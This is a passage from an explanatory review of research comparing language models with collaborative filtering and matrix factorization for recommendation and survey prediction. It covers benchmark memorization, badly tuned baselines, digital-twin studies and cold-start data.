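| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 60% | 8.9% | 0.123 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8% | 7.2% | 0.041 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 15% | 8.3% | 0.104 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 2.1% | 0.136 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4% | 3.8% | 0.057 |
| Matrix factorization | – | – | 0.036 |
| Popularity baseline | – | – | 0.025 |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that models which had memorized more also recommended better. This holds for the three GPT models, but Llama 3.3 70B recommended better than Llama 3.1 405B despite recalling less on both measures. Larger models also tend to know more about films in general, so a correlation across a few models can't show whether better recommendations come from memorized answers or ordinary knowledge.

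The evidence that models memorized individual people's choices is weaker than the evidence that they memorized titles. *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (Colacicco, Guida and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same university, used a program to search for prompts that would extract the data from two small Llama models. The best prompts recovered up to 26% of the film records but less than 0.1% of the user and rating records. The earlier study had reported recovering 11–13% of user records and about 6% of the choices from the same two models.

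Colacicco and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activations, to tell real records from invented ones. It was right about 92% of the time for film titles and 53% for ratings, compared with 50% for guessing. The high score for titles may only mean the model can recognize real films. The follow-up didn't include GPT-4o, so larger models may have memorized more.

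Memorized choices can inflate a recommender's test scores. In *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) deliberately fine-tuned a language model on a tenth of MovieLens-1M, including some of the test data, and built a recommender on top of it. AUC rose from about 0.74 to 0.96 for pairs of users and films that the model had seen, but only from about 0.74 to 0.76 for unseen pairs, so nearly all of the improvement came from memorization.

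However, leaks don't always raise scores. When Zhang and colleagues mixed the MovieLens data with a larger amount of data from six unrelated sources, TALLRec, a recommender built by fine-tuning a language model, did 12% worse on films. It did 6% better on books with the same kind of mixture. The experiment used a much higher proportion of recommendation data than ordinary pretraining, where the same records would be a tiny part of the text, so the effect on a commercial model could be much smaller.

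A model can also benefit from familiarity with the items without having seen the test answers. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, models generally did better in product categories whose item names were more common in a large collection of web text. This familiarity would help in a working system too, but a good result on famous films may not carry over to a shop that sells obscure products.

Some researchers have already changed how they run their tests because they suspect memorization. *Barlow Twins for Sequential Recommendation* (2025) left out language models partly for this reason, and partly because of their cost and their weaker results on data without useful text. This prevents a language model from winning unfairly, but it also means the paper can't show which approach is better.

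Another option is to recalculate scores with every leaked example marked wrong, as *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes. That paper, which is about AI benchmarks in general, found that some public models could write out complete test questions that were nowhere in their prompts. Testing on new data is a simpler safeguard. *Rushes* came out after GPT-5, so GPT-5 is unlikely to have seen its players' choices in training.

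### Badly tuned rivals

Recommender research had a problem with weak baselines before language models arrived. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 recommendation algorithms presented at leading conferences, many of them neural networks. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and simple methods such as nearest neighbors could often beat six of those. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural approaches. One explanation the first study discusses is the choice of baselines, since a new method can look like an advance if researchers compare it with a weak version of an old one.

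Wang's study tested LightGCN, a form of collaborative filtering that treats users and items as a network. With its initial settings, LightGCN retrieved the right film for 0.19% of users, the same rate as choosing 100 films at random. Comparing a language model with this version would have meant comparing it with chance. After Wang tried different values for the length of the vectors, the learning rate and two other settings, LightGCN's success rate rose to 3.84%, higher than that of the standard matrix factorization method in the same test.

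Something similar may have happened in Di Palma and colleagues' test, where matrix factorization scored 0.036 and the popularity baseline scored 0.025. MovieLens-1M has about 130 training ratings per user, which should be enough to give matrix factorization a much clearer lead. GPT-4o scored 0.195, more than five times as high as matrix factorization, but part of the gap may come from a poor baseline and part from memorization.

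The choice of baseline affects a comparison, as do the baseline's settings. Many papers use SASRec, which *What Makes a Good Semantic ID for Generative Recommendation?* (2026) describes as a strong baseline. In Wang's tests, SASRec retrieved 99% fewer correct items than matrix factorization on beauty products and 47% fewer on films. Its results also depend on how researchers train it. *Barlow Twins for Sequential Recommendation* tried three training objectives for SASRec and used the best one for each dataset.

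These doubts apply to some of the most favorable results for language models. *Benchmarking LLMs in Recommendation Tasks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested up to 17 large models on fashion, news, video, books and music. Recommenders based on language models beat conventional ones, with the largest gains reaching 5% in AUC when predicting clicks and 170% in NDCG@10 when predicting the next item. The study's breadth makes it hard to dismiss, but the 170% gain means much less if tuning could have doubled the baseline's score.

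Researchers have started to repeat the 2019 audits on language-model recommenders, one system at a time. *RecRankerEval* (2025) re-examines RecRanker, an early system that fine-tuned a language model to rank items, and varies the dataset, the language model, the choice of training users and the method that supplies the initial recommendations. *Reproducibility in Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, cites a similar study of P5, another system. Neither study is as broad as the 2019 audits.

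Language models can be badly tuned too, and then the test favors the classical method. In one of Wang's tests with the right film inserted, changing the prompt raised a language model's NDCG@10 from 0.054 to 0.081. Tuning matrix factorization carefully while trying only one prompt biases the comparison, just as tuning only the language model does.

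## Why do other people's choices help so much?

Other people's choices help because tastes are correlated. If most people who like one film also like another, then whether someone likes the first is evidence about whether they will like the second. Collaborative filtering can learn this correlation from recorded choices, whereas a language model has to learn it from text, which may not mention it.

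### A few numbers per person

Suppose a service has 10,000 users and 5,000 items, so its table of ratings has 50 million cells. If the cells were unrelated, no method could fill the empty ones. Matrix factorization assumes they are closely related. With 20 numbers for each user and 20 for each item, the model has only (10,000 + 5,000) × 20 = 300,000 numbers to learn, plus one offset per user and per item. If people have filled 1% of the table, the model has 500,000 ratings to learn from.

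A table is low-rank when a few numbers per row and per column are enough to reproduce it. In the simplest case, a table of ratings needs one number per person and one per film. Suppose a person's rating differs from the film's average by the product of these two numbers, and *Alien*, *Speed* and *Amélie* have the numbers 1, 0.5 and −1. If a newcomer rates *Alien* two stars above its average, the newcomer's number must be 2. The model then predicts that the newcomer will rate *Speed* one star above its average and *Amélie* two stars below.

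One rating was enough because the films already had numbers, which came from other people's ratings. In the larger example, the average user has rated 50 items and the average item has 100 ratings. The model uses a person's 50 ratings to estimate 20 numbers for that person, and gets the item vectors mostly from everyone else's ratings. Real tastes are only roughly low-rank, and ratings are noisy, so 20 ratings aren't enough to estimate 20 numbers well. The model also misses any taste that few other people share.

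### What co-choice reveals about an item

When someone rates a film higher than the model predicted, gradient descent moves the film's vector toward that person's user vector. After many ratings, the film's vector reflects what kind of person likes it. The same applies to books. Two crime novels might both have blurbs about a detective returning to her home village. If readers who like one also like slow literary fiction, and readers who like the other prefer puzzles, the novels end up with different vectors, even though the difference isn't in the blurbs and the model has no label for it.

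Music shows how hard these connections can be to guess. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Tastes without distinction*, used a 2012 survey that asked 9,249 Americans which of 17 genres they liked. They then had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 answer as each respondent, using seven facts such as age, race, education and income. To measure how closely two genres are linked, they used Cramér's V, which is 0 when liking one says nothing about liking the other and 1 when it settles the matter:

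| Pair of genres | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Blues and bluegrass | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| Blues and classic rock | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Country and bluegrass | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Hip-hop and bluegrass | 0.07 | 0.61 |

Across all 136 pairs, the links in the models' answers barely correlated with the real ones (0.06). Cramér's V doesn't show direction, so the 0.61 may mean that simulated hip-hop fans disliked bluegrass. The models are from 2025 and were given only demographic facts, which pushes them toward stereotypes. The result doesn't show what a newer model would infer from a person's actual choices.

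Language models do capture some connections of this kind. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave three open-weight models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them fill in a different one as that person. Across 139 pairs of questionnaires, the correlations in the simulated answers tracked the human ones fairly well (0.70 to 0.73), mainly because the models got the direction of the correlations right. Psychologists have written a great deal about how the traits these questionnaires measure are related, which probably helped.

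Even so, the models predicted individuals poorly. The correlation between a person's simulated and real scores averaged 0.15 to 0.21. When Lee and Wang gave Llama 3.1 70B answers to fourteen questionnaires instead of one, the average rose to 0.42.

### How much individual preference do language models miss?

The most careful measurements come from research on digital twins, language models that answer survey questions as a particular real person. Many of these studies use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions on topics such as personality, reasoning and economic preferences. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) invited the same people to join 19 new studies, together called the Megastudy, and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

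The correlation between twins and people averaged 0.20 with the full record in the prompt, 0.15 with demographic facts alone, and 0.08 with no personal information. The twins looked much better on accuracy, which Peng and colleagues define as 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. Twins with the full record scored 0.748, but the same model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

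Low correlations could mean that the twins miss something real about people, or that people answer partly at random. *Item-Mean Surrogates* separates these explanations using 49 Twin-2K-500 questions that participants answered twice, typically about four weeks apart.

Suppose the average answer to a question is 60 on a scale from 0 to 100, and Ana answers 80, which is 20 points above the item mean. If she could answer many times without remembering her earlier answers, her answers might average 74. Then 14 of the 20 points are stable and 6 are noise. If Ana's stable answers across all questions average 4 points above the item means, then 4 of the 14 stable points are the person signal and the other 10 are the person-by-item signal. The person signal corresponds to the user offset in matrix factorization.

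Nobody can make this split exactly for one person, but repeated answers from about 2,000 people show how large each part is overall. This table gives each part's share of the variance in deviations. It also shows how much of each stable part the researchers could recover from the person's own earlier answer to the same question, and from a GPT-4.1-mini twin that hadn't seen that answer:

| Part of the deviation | Share of variance | Recovered from earlier answer | Recovered by the twin |
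|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 38.8% | – | – |
| Person signal | 6.4% | 88% | 32% |
| Person-by-item signal | 54.8% | 58% | 10% |

The two stable parts add up to 61.2%, which the researchers call the test–retest ceiling. The figure comes from the correlation between the two sets of answers, after subtracting each question's mean. Noise on the two occasions is unrelated, so only the stable part makes the answers agree:

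correlation = stable variance / (stable variance + noise variance) = 0.612

A perfect predictor would predict the stable part but not the noise, so it could explain at most 61.2% of the variance. The person's earlier answer also contains noise, so it recovers only 58% of the person-by-item signal.

The researchers score the twins with de-meaned R². They subtract each question's mean human answer from the real answer and the prediction, correlate the results across all people and questions, and square the correlation. Predicting which questions get high answers from everyone therefore doesn't raise the score. The Twin-2K-500 twins scored 5.3%, about 9% of the ceiling. In the Megastudy, GPT-4.1 scored 4.4%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.21.

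The twins did capture a little about individuals. When the researchers swapped predictions between participants in the Megastudy, the score fell from 4.4% to below 0.04%. But the item mean still beat the twins on ordinary accuracy, measured from 0 to 100, by 76.9 to 75.8 in the Megastudy and 75.6 to 72.7 on Twin-2K-500. It also won on two other datasets, an election survey and a collection of social science experiments.

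### The same records with other people's answers

The researchers also tested how much other people's answers helped interpret the twins' records. They used ridge regression, which gives each fact in a record a weight and penalizes large weights, much as matrix factorization does. For each question, they fitted the weights to some participants' records and answers, then predicted the answers of the participants they had left out.

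| Dataset | Language model | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| Megastudy | 4.4% | 9.0% |
| Twin-2K-500 | 5.3% | 15.4% |

The regression therefore explained two to three times as much of the variation between people. It isn't strictly collaborative filtering, because the records include demographic facts, but it relies on other people in the same way. Hundreds of other people's scores and answers make it possible to estimate how much a personality score should change someone's answer to an unfamiliar question, which can't be estimated from the score alone.

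The comparison is deliberately unequal, since the language model was given nobody's answers to the question. It shows that the records contained more information than the model extracted, but not that the model was bad at reasoning from what it had. The regression's 15.4% is still only a quarter of the ceiling. The rest may depend on things the records don't contain, or on patterns too complicated for a weighted sum.

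Fine-tuning did not solve the problem. In the Megastudy, it widened the spread of GPT-4.1's predictions from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the differences between twins matched the differences between real people less closely. The person-by-item signal that the twins recovered fell from 4.3 percentage points of the variance to 1.7. In Twin-2K-500, fine-tuning GPT-4.1-mini reduced this signal from 5.7 points to 0.5.

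The Megastudy training used participants' answers to earlier questions, not other people's answers to the test questions. That difference seems to matter a great deal. The collection of experiments includes a language model fine-tuned on 170 studies. Its de-meaned R² was 7.6% on those studies and 0.7% on 40 new ones, while GPT-4o-mini, without that fine-tuning, scored 1.5% and 1.8%. Some of the 7.6% may be memorization, since the model may have seen the same answers in training.

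### What the 85% figure shows

The main counterevidence comes from twins built from long interviews. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Participants also answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American life and attitudes, then again two weeks later.

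The original version of the study became known for finding that the twins matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The 85% is not the share of answers the twins got right.

In a revised version of the study, people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Giving everyone the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, or 75% of that consistency rate. On these figures, a ratio of 85% is only 10 points above what a predictor could get without knowing anything about the person. The same problem appears in Twin-2K-500, where *Item-Mean Surrogates* reports that the twins reached 89% of people's own consistency and the item mean reached 93%.

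A ratio of 100% wouldn't mean perfect prediction either. Suppose someone answers "yes" to a question 80% of the time. Two of their answers match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a program that always predicts "yes" is right 80% of the time.

The 85% figure is still evidence that the twins knew something about individuals, and the revised study makes a stronger case. It uses Claude Opus 5.5, removes survey questions that duplicate interview questions, and hides the answer the model has to predict. It also includes methods that learned from other participants' answers to the same questions:

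| Method | Information about the person | Learned from other people's answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | none | yes | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | demographics | no | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | survey | no | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | interview | no | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | interview and survey | no | 72.8% |
| Decision trees | survey and demographics | yes | 72.6% |
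| Qwen3.5-27B | interview and survey | no | 69.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | demographics | yes | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, fine-tuned | interview and survey | yes | 75.2% |

Given the interview and survey, Claude did as well as the decision trees, a classical method that predicts an answer by repeatedly splitting people according to their other answers. So a recent language model can match a classical predictor without seeing anyone else's answer to the question, if it has a detailed enough record of the person.

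The table also shows how much other people's answers help. With only the survey, Claude scored 3.3 points below the trees, which used much the same information about each person. With only 50 other people's answers per question, the trees were right 60.9% of the time, and they needed about 200 to match Claude. Claude's general knowledge therefore helped about as much as 200 people's answers. But the trees couldn't make much use of the interviews. When Park and colleagues gave them a numerical summary of each transcript instead of the survey, the trees scored 61.6%, well below the 69.4% Claude reached by reading the transcripts.

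Fine-tuning on other people's answers raised Qwen's score by 6.2 points when the model also had the interview and survey. With demographics alone, the fine-tuned model got only 62.2% right. Other people's answers helped most when combined with detailed information about the person. Matrix factorization also combines them this way.

These twins did much better than those in *Item-Mean Surrogates*. The newer model explains only part of the difference, because GPT-4o, from 2024, still scored 68.3% with the same interviews and surveys, about 9 points above predicting the most common answer. The records were probably also more relevant to the questions. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

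The advantage disappeared where the records were less relevant. Participants also played five economic games, in which they decided how much money to share or risk. Claude's predictions from the interview and survey had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for predicting the average choice.

The twins in *Item-Mean Surrogates* show the same pattern. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter of the person-by-item signal. On 29 questions outside that task, where the signal was almost as large, it recovered less than 1%.

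### Putting other people's choices in the prompt

If language models mainly lack other people's choices, supplying some of them should help. Pouryousef and Montazer tested this on MovieLens 100K, which has 100,000 ratings from 943 users. They hid 20% of each user's ratings and asked GPT-4.1-mini to recommend ten films. A separate program picked out similar users, and the prompt gave their ratings in one of four forms:

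- complete lists of ratings, including films the target person had already rated
- unseen films only, grouped into liked, neutral and disliked
- unseen films only, with an instruction to reason from the patterns
- the same reasoning prompt, with each film's average rating and number of ratings added

As the researchers added more similar users, the recommendations improved with the two reasoning prompts but got worse with the other two. Leaving out films the person had seen can't explain the difference, because the prompt with the three groups also left them out. Pouryousef and Montazer conclude that the language model beats matrix factorization when the prompt presents relevant information clearly and asks the model to reason from it.

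The result supports the idea that missing data is a large part of the problem, but it doesn't show that GPT-4.1-mini can do collaborative filtering by itself. The separate program had already done the hardest part, finding similar people among hundreds of users. The study doesn't compare GPT-4.1-mini with a nearest-neighbor method, which could have averaged the same people's ratings without a language model. GPT-4.1-mini may also have memorized some of the MovieLens data.

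Wang's experiment with GPT-4o mini suggests a similar limit, since the model improved mainly by following the collaborative filtering ranks in its prompt more closely.

### Which explanation fits best?

Language models could predict less well because they lack other people's choices, because they can't make good use of the information they have, or because their training pulls them toward typical answers. The first explanation has the strongest support. In both the ridge regression test and Park and colleagues' survey comparison, methods that had learned from other people's answers to the same question beat language models that had similar records but hadn't learned from those answers. Fine-tuning on such answers also improved Qwen, whereas fine-tuning on other questions made the Megastudy twins worse.

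Language models can also be badly wrong about what people in general like. In the music survey, 19% of respondents liked folk music, but GPT-4.1 predicted that 82% did. The same weakness may have hurt GPT-5's results in *Rushes*.

Some evidence suggests that models also fail to use the information they have. GPT-4.1-mini made worse recommendations when it received more neighbors as plain lists, although extra neighbors shouldn't hurt. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on a Dutch survey that follows the same people over time. The long record of each person helped GPT-5.4 only slightly. It matched 47.8% of answers with no personal information, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% when it also had a profile and relevant earlier answers.

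But a long record may contain little that is relevant to the question. In Zhang and Ma (2026), *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, twins predicted personality answers almost as well from a small set of relevant facts as from the full record. *Item-Mean Surrogates* leaves open whether its records lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it. The ridge regression shows that the records held some usable information, but finding it required other people's answers. The model may therefore have failed to use that information partly because it lacked those answers.

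The idea that training pulls models toward typical answers is the weakest of the three. Models' predictions usually vary less than people's answers. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given only demographic facts, the spread of its answers was 70% of the human spread. But a predictor with little information about each person should stay close to the average. If its predictions have a correlation of *r* with the real answers, its squared error is lowest when their spread is *r* times the human spread. For GPT-4.1 in the Megastudy, *r* was about 0.21, so the best spread would have been about 21% of the human spread. The actual spread was 63%, so the predictions varied too much for how little information the model had.

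Making the predictions more varied doesn't fix this. When Zhang and Ma adjusted their twins' answers to match the human distribution, the correlation with real people's answers on individual questions fell for every model they tested.

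## When do language models predict better?

Language models tend to predict better when a service has recorded few choices and its users have written about what they like. On data from Amazon and Goodreads, a language model given each person's reviews predicted about as well as matrix factorization trained on roughly a million recorded interactions. Matrix factorization predicted better when it was trained on much more data.

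### Three kinds of missing data

Matrix factorization has trouble with a new user, a new item and a new platform. The simplest version, with one number per person and one per film, shows why. Suppose the model already has the films' numbers and needs to find a person's number, *u*. It picks the *u* that makes this total as small as possible, where a deviation is the gap between the person's rating and the film's average:

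sum of (deviation − *u* × film number)² + λ*u*²

Setting the derivative to zero gives

*u* = sum of (film number × deviation) / (sum of (film number)² + λ)

Let λ be 1, and let *Alien*, *Speed* and *Amélie* have the numbers 1, 0.5 and −1. A newcomer who rates *Alien* two stars above its average gets *u* = 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. If the newcomer then rates *Speed* one star above its average and *Amélie* two stars below, *u* rises to 4.5 / 3.25, or about 1.4. Without the penalty, *u* would be 2, and more ratings like these would bring it closer to 2.

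For a new user, both sums and *u* are zero, which leaves only each film's average. A language model can do better if the user has described their taste in a sentence or two, or has written reviews elsewhere.

The same formula applies to a new item with the roles of user and item swapped, so a film that nobody has rated also gets the number zero. Its offset is zero too, which leaves only the overall mean and the user's offset. If the overall mean is 3.5 and a user's offset is −0.2, the model predicts a rating of 3.3 for every new film. It therefore provides no basis for recommending one new film over another, whereas a language model can use their plots and cast lists.

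Language models can predict better on a new platform, where neither the people nor the films have useful numbers yet. Someone might rate 30 films, but if the films' numbers are still close to zero, the top of the fraction will also be close to zero. With 1,000 people, 1,000 films and 20 numbers for each, the classical method has to learn 40,000 numbers, perhaps from only 5,000 ratings. A language model already has some general knowledge of which tastes go together, although that knowledge can be wrong.

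Programs could use text long before language models existed. *A Technique to Model Product Information and User Reviews (MPIUR)* describes content-based filtering, which recommends items by their attributes and so still works when few interactions are on record. Classic versions of this method compare keywords, so they can match a fan of "heist" films to a plot summary containing the word "heist". A language model can also make the match if the fan writes about "clever robberies" instead.

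But item text doesn't always make up for missing choices. In *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?*, traditional recommenders did much worse on all three datasets when they had no item history. A language model held up on two of the three, but it also received vectors learned by a collaborative filtering model. In the paper's main test on beauty products, a version with only text had an NDCG@10 of 0.001, compared with 0.025 for SimpleX.

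### How much data does matrix factorization need?

Cruz, Bjerre-Nielsen and colleagues, in *A Description is Worth a Million Clicks* (2026), measured how many interactions matrix factorization needs to catch up with a language model. They used three datasets from Amazon and three from Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books. The language model, GPT-5, read item descriptions and the user's past reviews, with no training on the task. They trained matrix factorization on increasingly large samples of the recorded interactions and kept the best of 154 versions at each sample size, so poor tuning is unlikely to explain the result.

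GPT-5 doesn't train on the recorded interactions, so its score stays the same as their number grows, while matrix factorization improves. Depending on the dataset, matrix factorization caught up with GPT-5 at 0.3 to 1 million interactions on Goodreads and at 0.8 to 10 million on Amazon.

The million interactions in the title are the total across all users, which a service would reach with 50,000 users who had each made 20 choices. GPT-5 could read reviews that the people in the test had already written, so they weren't new users. The experiment is therefore closest to the case of a new platform, which knows something about each person but has little data from everyone else.

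The total number of interactions alone doesn't reliably indicate whether a language model will predict better. *Rushes* contains only about 44,000 choices, far below any of these crossover points, yet matrix factorization predicted them better than GPT-5 did. One likely reason is that the players hadn't written anything about their tastes. Another is that the six stories contain far fewer options than Amazon has products, so each option had many more votes. A million interactions would average 200 per item across 5,000 items, but only two per item across 500,000.

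The test may also have favored GPT-5 in two ways. The NDCG@10 scores were mostly above 0.2, while Wang's scores with realistic retrieval were below 0.01, which suggests that the candidate sets were short and the task therefore easier for a language model. GPT-5 may also have seen some of the reviews in training, because Amazon and Goodreads publish them publicly online. Without these advantages, matrix factorization might have matched GPT-5 with less data.

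### What a review adds to a choice

To explain why text works so well, Cruz and colleagues turn to the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who argued in the 1960s that people value goods for their characteristics. On this view, a person's value for a book is a weighted sum:

value = (weight on characteristic 1 × amount in the book) + (weight on characteristic 2 × amount in the book) + …

This has the same form as the dot product in matrix factorization, with the person's weights as the user vector and the book's characteristics as the item vector. Matrix factorization has to learn both vectors from recorded choices, whereas a language model can estimate the characteristics from the book's description and the weights from what the person has written.

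Suppose a reader writes that she loved how slowly a novel unfolded but skipped the violent scenes. Her comment suggests a weight of +1 on slow pace and −1 on violence. A new novel that scores 0.9 for slow pace and 0.1 for violence gets a value of 0.8, and one that scores 0.4 for slow pace and 0.8 for violence gets −0.4. A program can therefore rank the two novels before anyone has bought either.

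A purchase record shows only that she bought the first novel, not whether she bought it for the pace, the setting or the cover, or as a present for her brother. Collaborative filtering can narrow down the possibilities by comparing her purchases with many other people's, which is one reason it needs so much data. Her review, by contrast, mentions two characteristics that thousands of other books share.

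Cruz and colleagues tested this idea by using language models to turn the text into a table of thousands of item characteristics and each user's stated preferences about them. Predictions from the table were as good as predictions from the original text. In an earlier workshop paper, the researchers had made the slightly weaker claim that a compact table keeps most of the predictive information.

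The result supports the view that reviews are useful because they reveal preferences about characteristics, not because of something harder to identify, such as writing style. It doesn't show that people choose by adding up weighted characteristics, since a table can predict well even if they choose in some other way, as long as the characteristics are correlated with what they care about.

Reviews and recorded choices also contain different information. A review can include the reason someone liked a book, while purchase records can show that its fans also buy a cookbook that no review of it mentions. In the full study, combining the two predicted better than any single model. In the workshop paper, which merged the predictions of separate models in simple ensembles, the best results consistently came from combining the interaction records, the text and the extracted table.

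### Richer input or a better predictor?

GPT-5 read reviews and descriptions, while matrix factorization used only records of which user had interacted with which item. GPT-5's success could come from having better information, from making better use of it, or both. Predictions from the extracted table were as good as predictions from the text, which suggests that the information matters a great deal. But language models had to read the text to produce the table, so their reading ability mattered too.

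Ryu and Yanaka (2025), in *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews*, tested the effect of the information more directly. They gave a language model five items that a person had rated and asked it to predict the person's rating of a sixth. One prompt contained the item descriptions and scores, and the other added the person's reviews. The model and the items were the same in both cases, so any improvement had to come from the reviews.

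The researchers ran this test with eight models on films, books and recipes, a total of 24 combinations. In all 24, adding reviews improved the Spearman correlation, which measures how well the predictions match the order of the real ratings. It also reduced the rating error (RMSE) in 21. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, improved most noticeably on films, where its correlation rose by 0.147 and its error fell by 13%.

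Ryu and Yanaka tested whether reviews helped only because some of the five items resembled the sixth. They compared the 351 film examples with the most similar items and the 351 with the least similar. Reviews raised the correlation for all eight models even in the dissimilar group. Several models, including o3, did better with reviews of dissimilar films than with only scores for similar ones. This is good evidence that the reviews revealed tastes that carry over from one kind of film to another.

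Reviews of particular items also led to better predictions than general statements such as "I like action movies". However, a language model had written those statements by summarizing the same reviews, so they couldn't contain anything the reviews didn't. The result therefore doesn't show that people describe their own tastes badly.

The comparison with classical methods is much weaker evidence. When given reviews, o3 predicted film ratings with lower error than matrix factorization, but the researchers had trained matrix factorization only on the ratings in the test prompts, about five per person. On books and recipes, even with reviews, the language models did worse than predicting each person's average rating. Most ratings in those two datasets were at or near the maximum, so a guess based on past ratings is hard to improve on.

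There is also some evidence that a strong language model can outperform a conventional recommender without reviews. In Lyu and Xia's test, GPT-6-Sol beat SASRec on books and video games without seeing any reviews, though it had item text that SASRec lacked. In Kang and colleagues' older test, a conventional neural recommender given the same information as the language models did about as well as the best of them. Richer input therefore seems to explain much of the advantage, though a newer model may also get more out of the same text.

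### A short description in place of ratings

People who have just joined a service usually haven't reviewed anything, but the service can ask them what they like. *Large Language Models are Competitive Near Cold-start Recommenders* (Sanner, Balog and colleagues, 2023) reports a controlled comparison of two ways of asking. The 153 paid participants first wrote short paragraphs about the films they liked and disliked, then named five films they liked and five they disliked.

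Each participant then rated 40 films. Twenty were random, half of them popular and half less well known. EASE, a collaborative filtering method, recommended another ten based on the films the person had named. The last ten came from a text search that matched the person's description against Amazon film reviews. Participants also rated films they hadn't seen, after reading a short synopsis.

The language model was a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters. The researchers put the person's description or favorite films in a prompt and measured how probable the model considered each film's title as a continuation. They ranked the films by this probability. In the few-shot version below, the prompt also contained examples from three other participants. The scores are NDCG@10, with extra credit for films that the person rated four or five stars:

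| Method | What it knew about the person | 20 random films | Unseen films | All 40 films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | nothing | 0.532 | 0.511 | 0.504 |
| Popularity baseline | nothing | 0.624 | 0.534 | 0.595 |
| Matrix factorization | named films | 0.644 | 0.573 | 0.644 |
| EASE | named films | 0.592 | 0.559 | 0.673 |
| Text search | description | 0.623 | 0.542 | 0.519 |
| Language model | named films | 0.636 | 0.572 | 0.664 |
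| Language model | description | 0.650 | 0.571 | 0.640 |
| Language model | both | 0.640 | 0.570 | 0.663 |

The random films give the fairest comparison, because the full set of 40 includes EASE's own recommendations. On these, the language model with a description scored highest at 0.650, followed by matrix factorization at 0.644. The margins of error are about 0.03, so the two were effectively tied. They were also tied on unseen films.

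Matrix factorization needed a few named films to predict well. For someone who has named none, it can use only averages or popularity. The popularity baseline scored 0.624 on the random films and 0.534 on the unseen ones, and the language model with a description beat it by 0.026 and 0.037. Both gaps are about one margin of error, so the evidence that a description helps a completely new user is encouraging but not strong.

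Participants also typically took less time to describe what they liked (67 seconds) than to name five films (174 seconds). Many of the descriptions were probably not very informative. In the examples that Sanner and colleagues print, participants mostly name a genre and say how it makes them feel. More detailed descriptions might help more.

Sanner and colleagues found little or no benefit from giving the language model both the description and the films, whereas Cruz and colleagues found a gain from combining text with recorded choices. These results are compatible because Sanner and colleagues added a few film titles to a prompt, while Cruz and colleagues added a model that had learned from many other people's choices.

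Sanner and colleagues also found no benefit from telling the model what people disliked. But in the test with descriptions, the published scores and margins of error are identical to three decimal places with and without the dislikes, on every set of films. Different prompts would be very unlikely to produce such identical results, so there may be a mistake in the table or the experiment. The test with disliked films doesn't have this problem, and it also showed no meaningful improvement.

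### Exceptions at both ends

Language models don't always predict better when data is scarce. The beauty dataset in Wang's study has 938 users and 1,416 items. Even if every user had interacted with every item, there would be only 1.3 million interactions, so the real number was far below a million. Based on the Amazon crossover points alone, a language model should have easily beaten collaborative filtering on this dataset, but none beat it significantly.

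Poor retrieval limited the language models in that study. A random list of 100 beauty products would contain the right one 7.1% of the time, and lists from the best tuned retrieval methods did so less than 12.3% of the time. Collaborative filtering also couldn't retrieve 1,010 test items in the film data because they never appeared in the training records. Adding a text-based search found more of the right beauty products but didn't improve the final ranking.

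A new platform may gain little from a language model that only reorders a weak recommender's output. Cruz and colleagues got their result by giving a language model a reasonable list and the user's own reviews, and a new platform might have neither.

At the other extreme, text seems to add only a little when a service has a lot of data on each person. Damianou (2026), in *Textual User Taste*, describes a Spotify system that writes taste profiles for millions of listeners. Adding the profiles to the vectors Spotify already learns from behavior improved predictions of future tracks by 0.6% and search rankings by 2.2%. These gains may be small partly because the system writes the profiles mainly from listening records, so they repeat much of what the vectors contain. The profiles also handled negation and short-term changes in taste poorly. Averages across all users can also hide the advantage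 that written profiles have for exploratory viewers, because these viewers can be a minority. Agah (2026), in *When LLM-Inferred User Context Adds Value in Production Streaming Recommendation*, found that about four-fifths of a streaming service's users were habitual viewers instead.

### Which method is likely to win?

The best method depends on the amount and kind of data. The thresholds in this table come from particular datasets and could be quite different elsewhere, especially on a service with many more or fewer items.

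| Amount of data | Type of data | Likely winner | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history for this person, many votes per option | choices only | popularity baseline | Xu and colleagues |
| No history for this person, established service | short description of tastes | language model, by a small margin over popularity | Sanner and colleagues |
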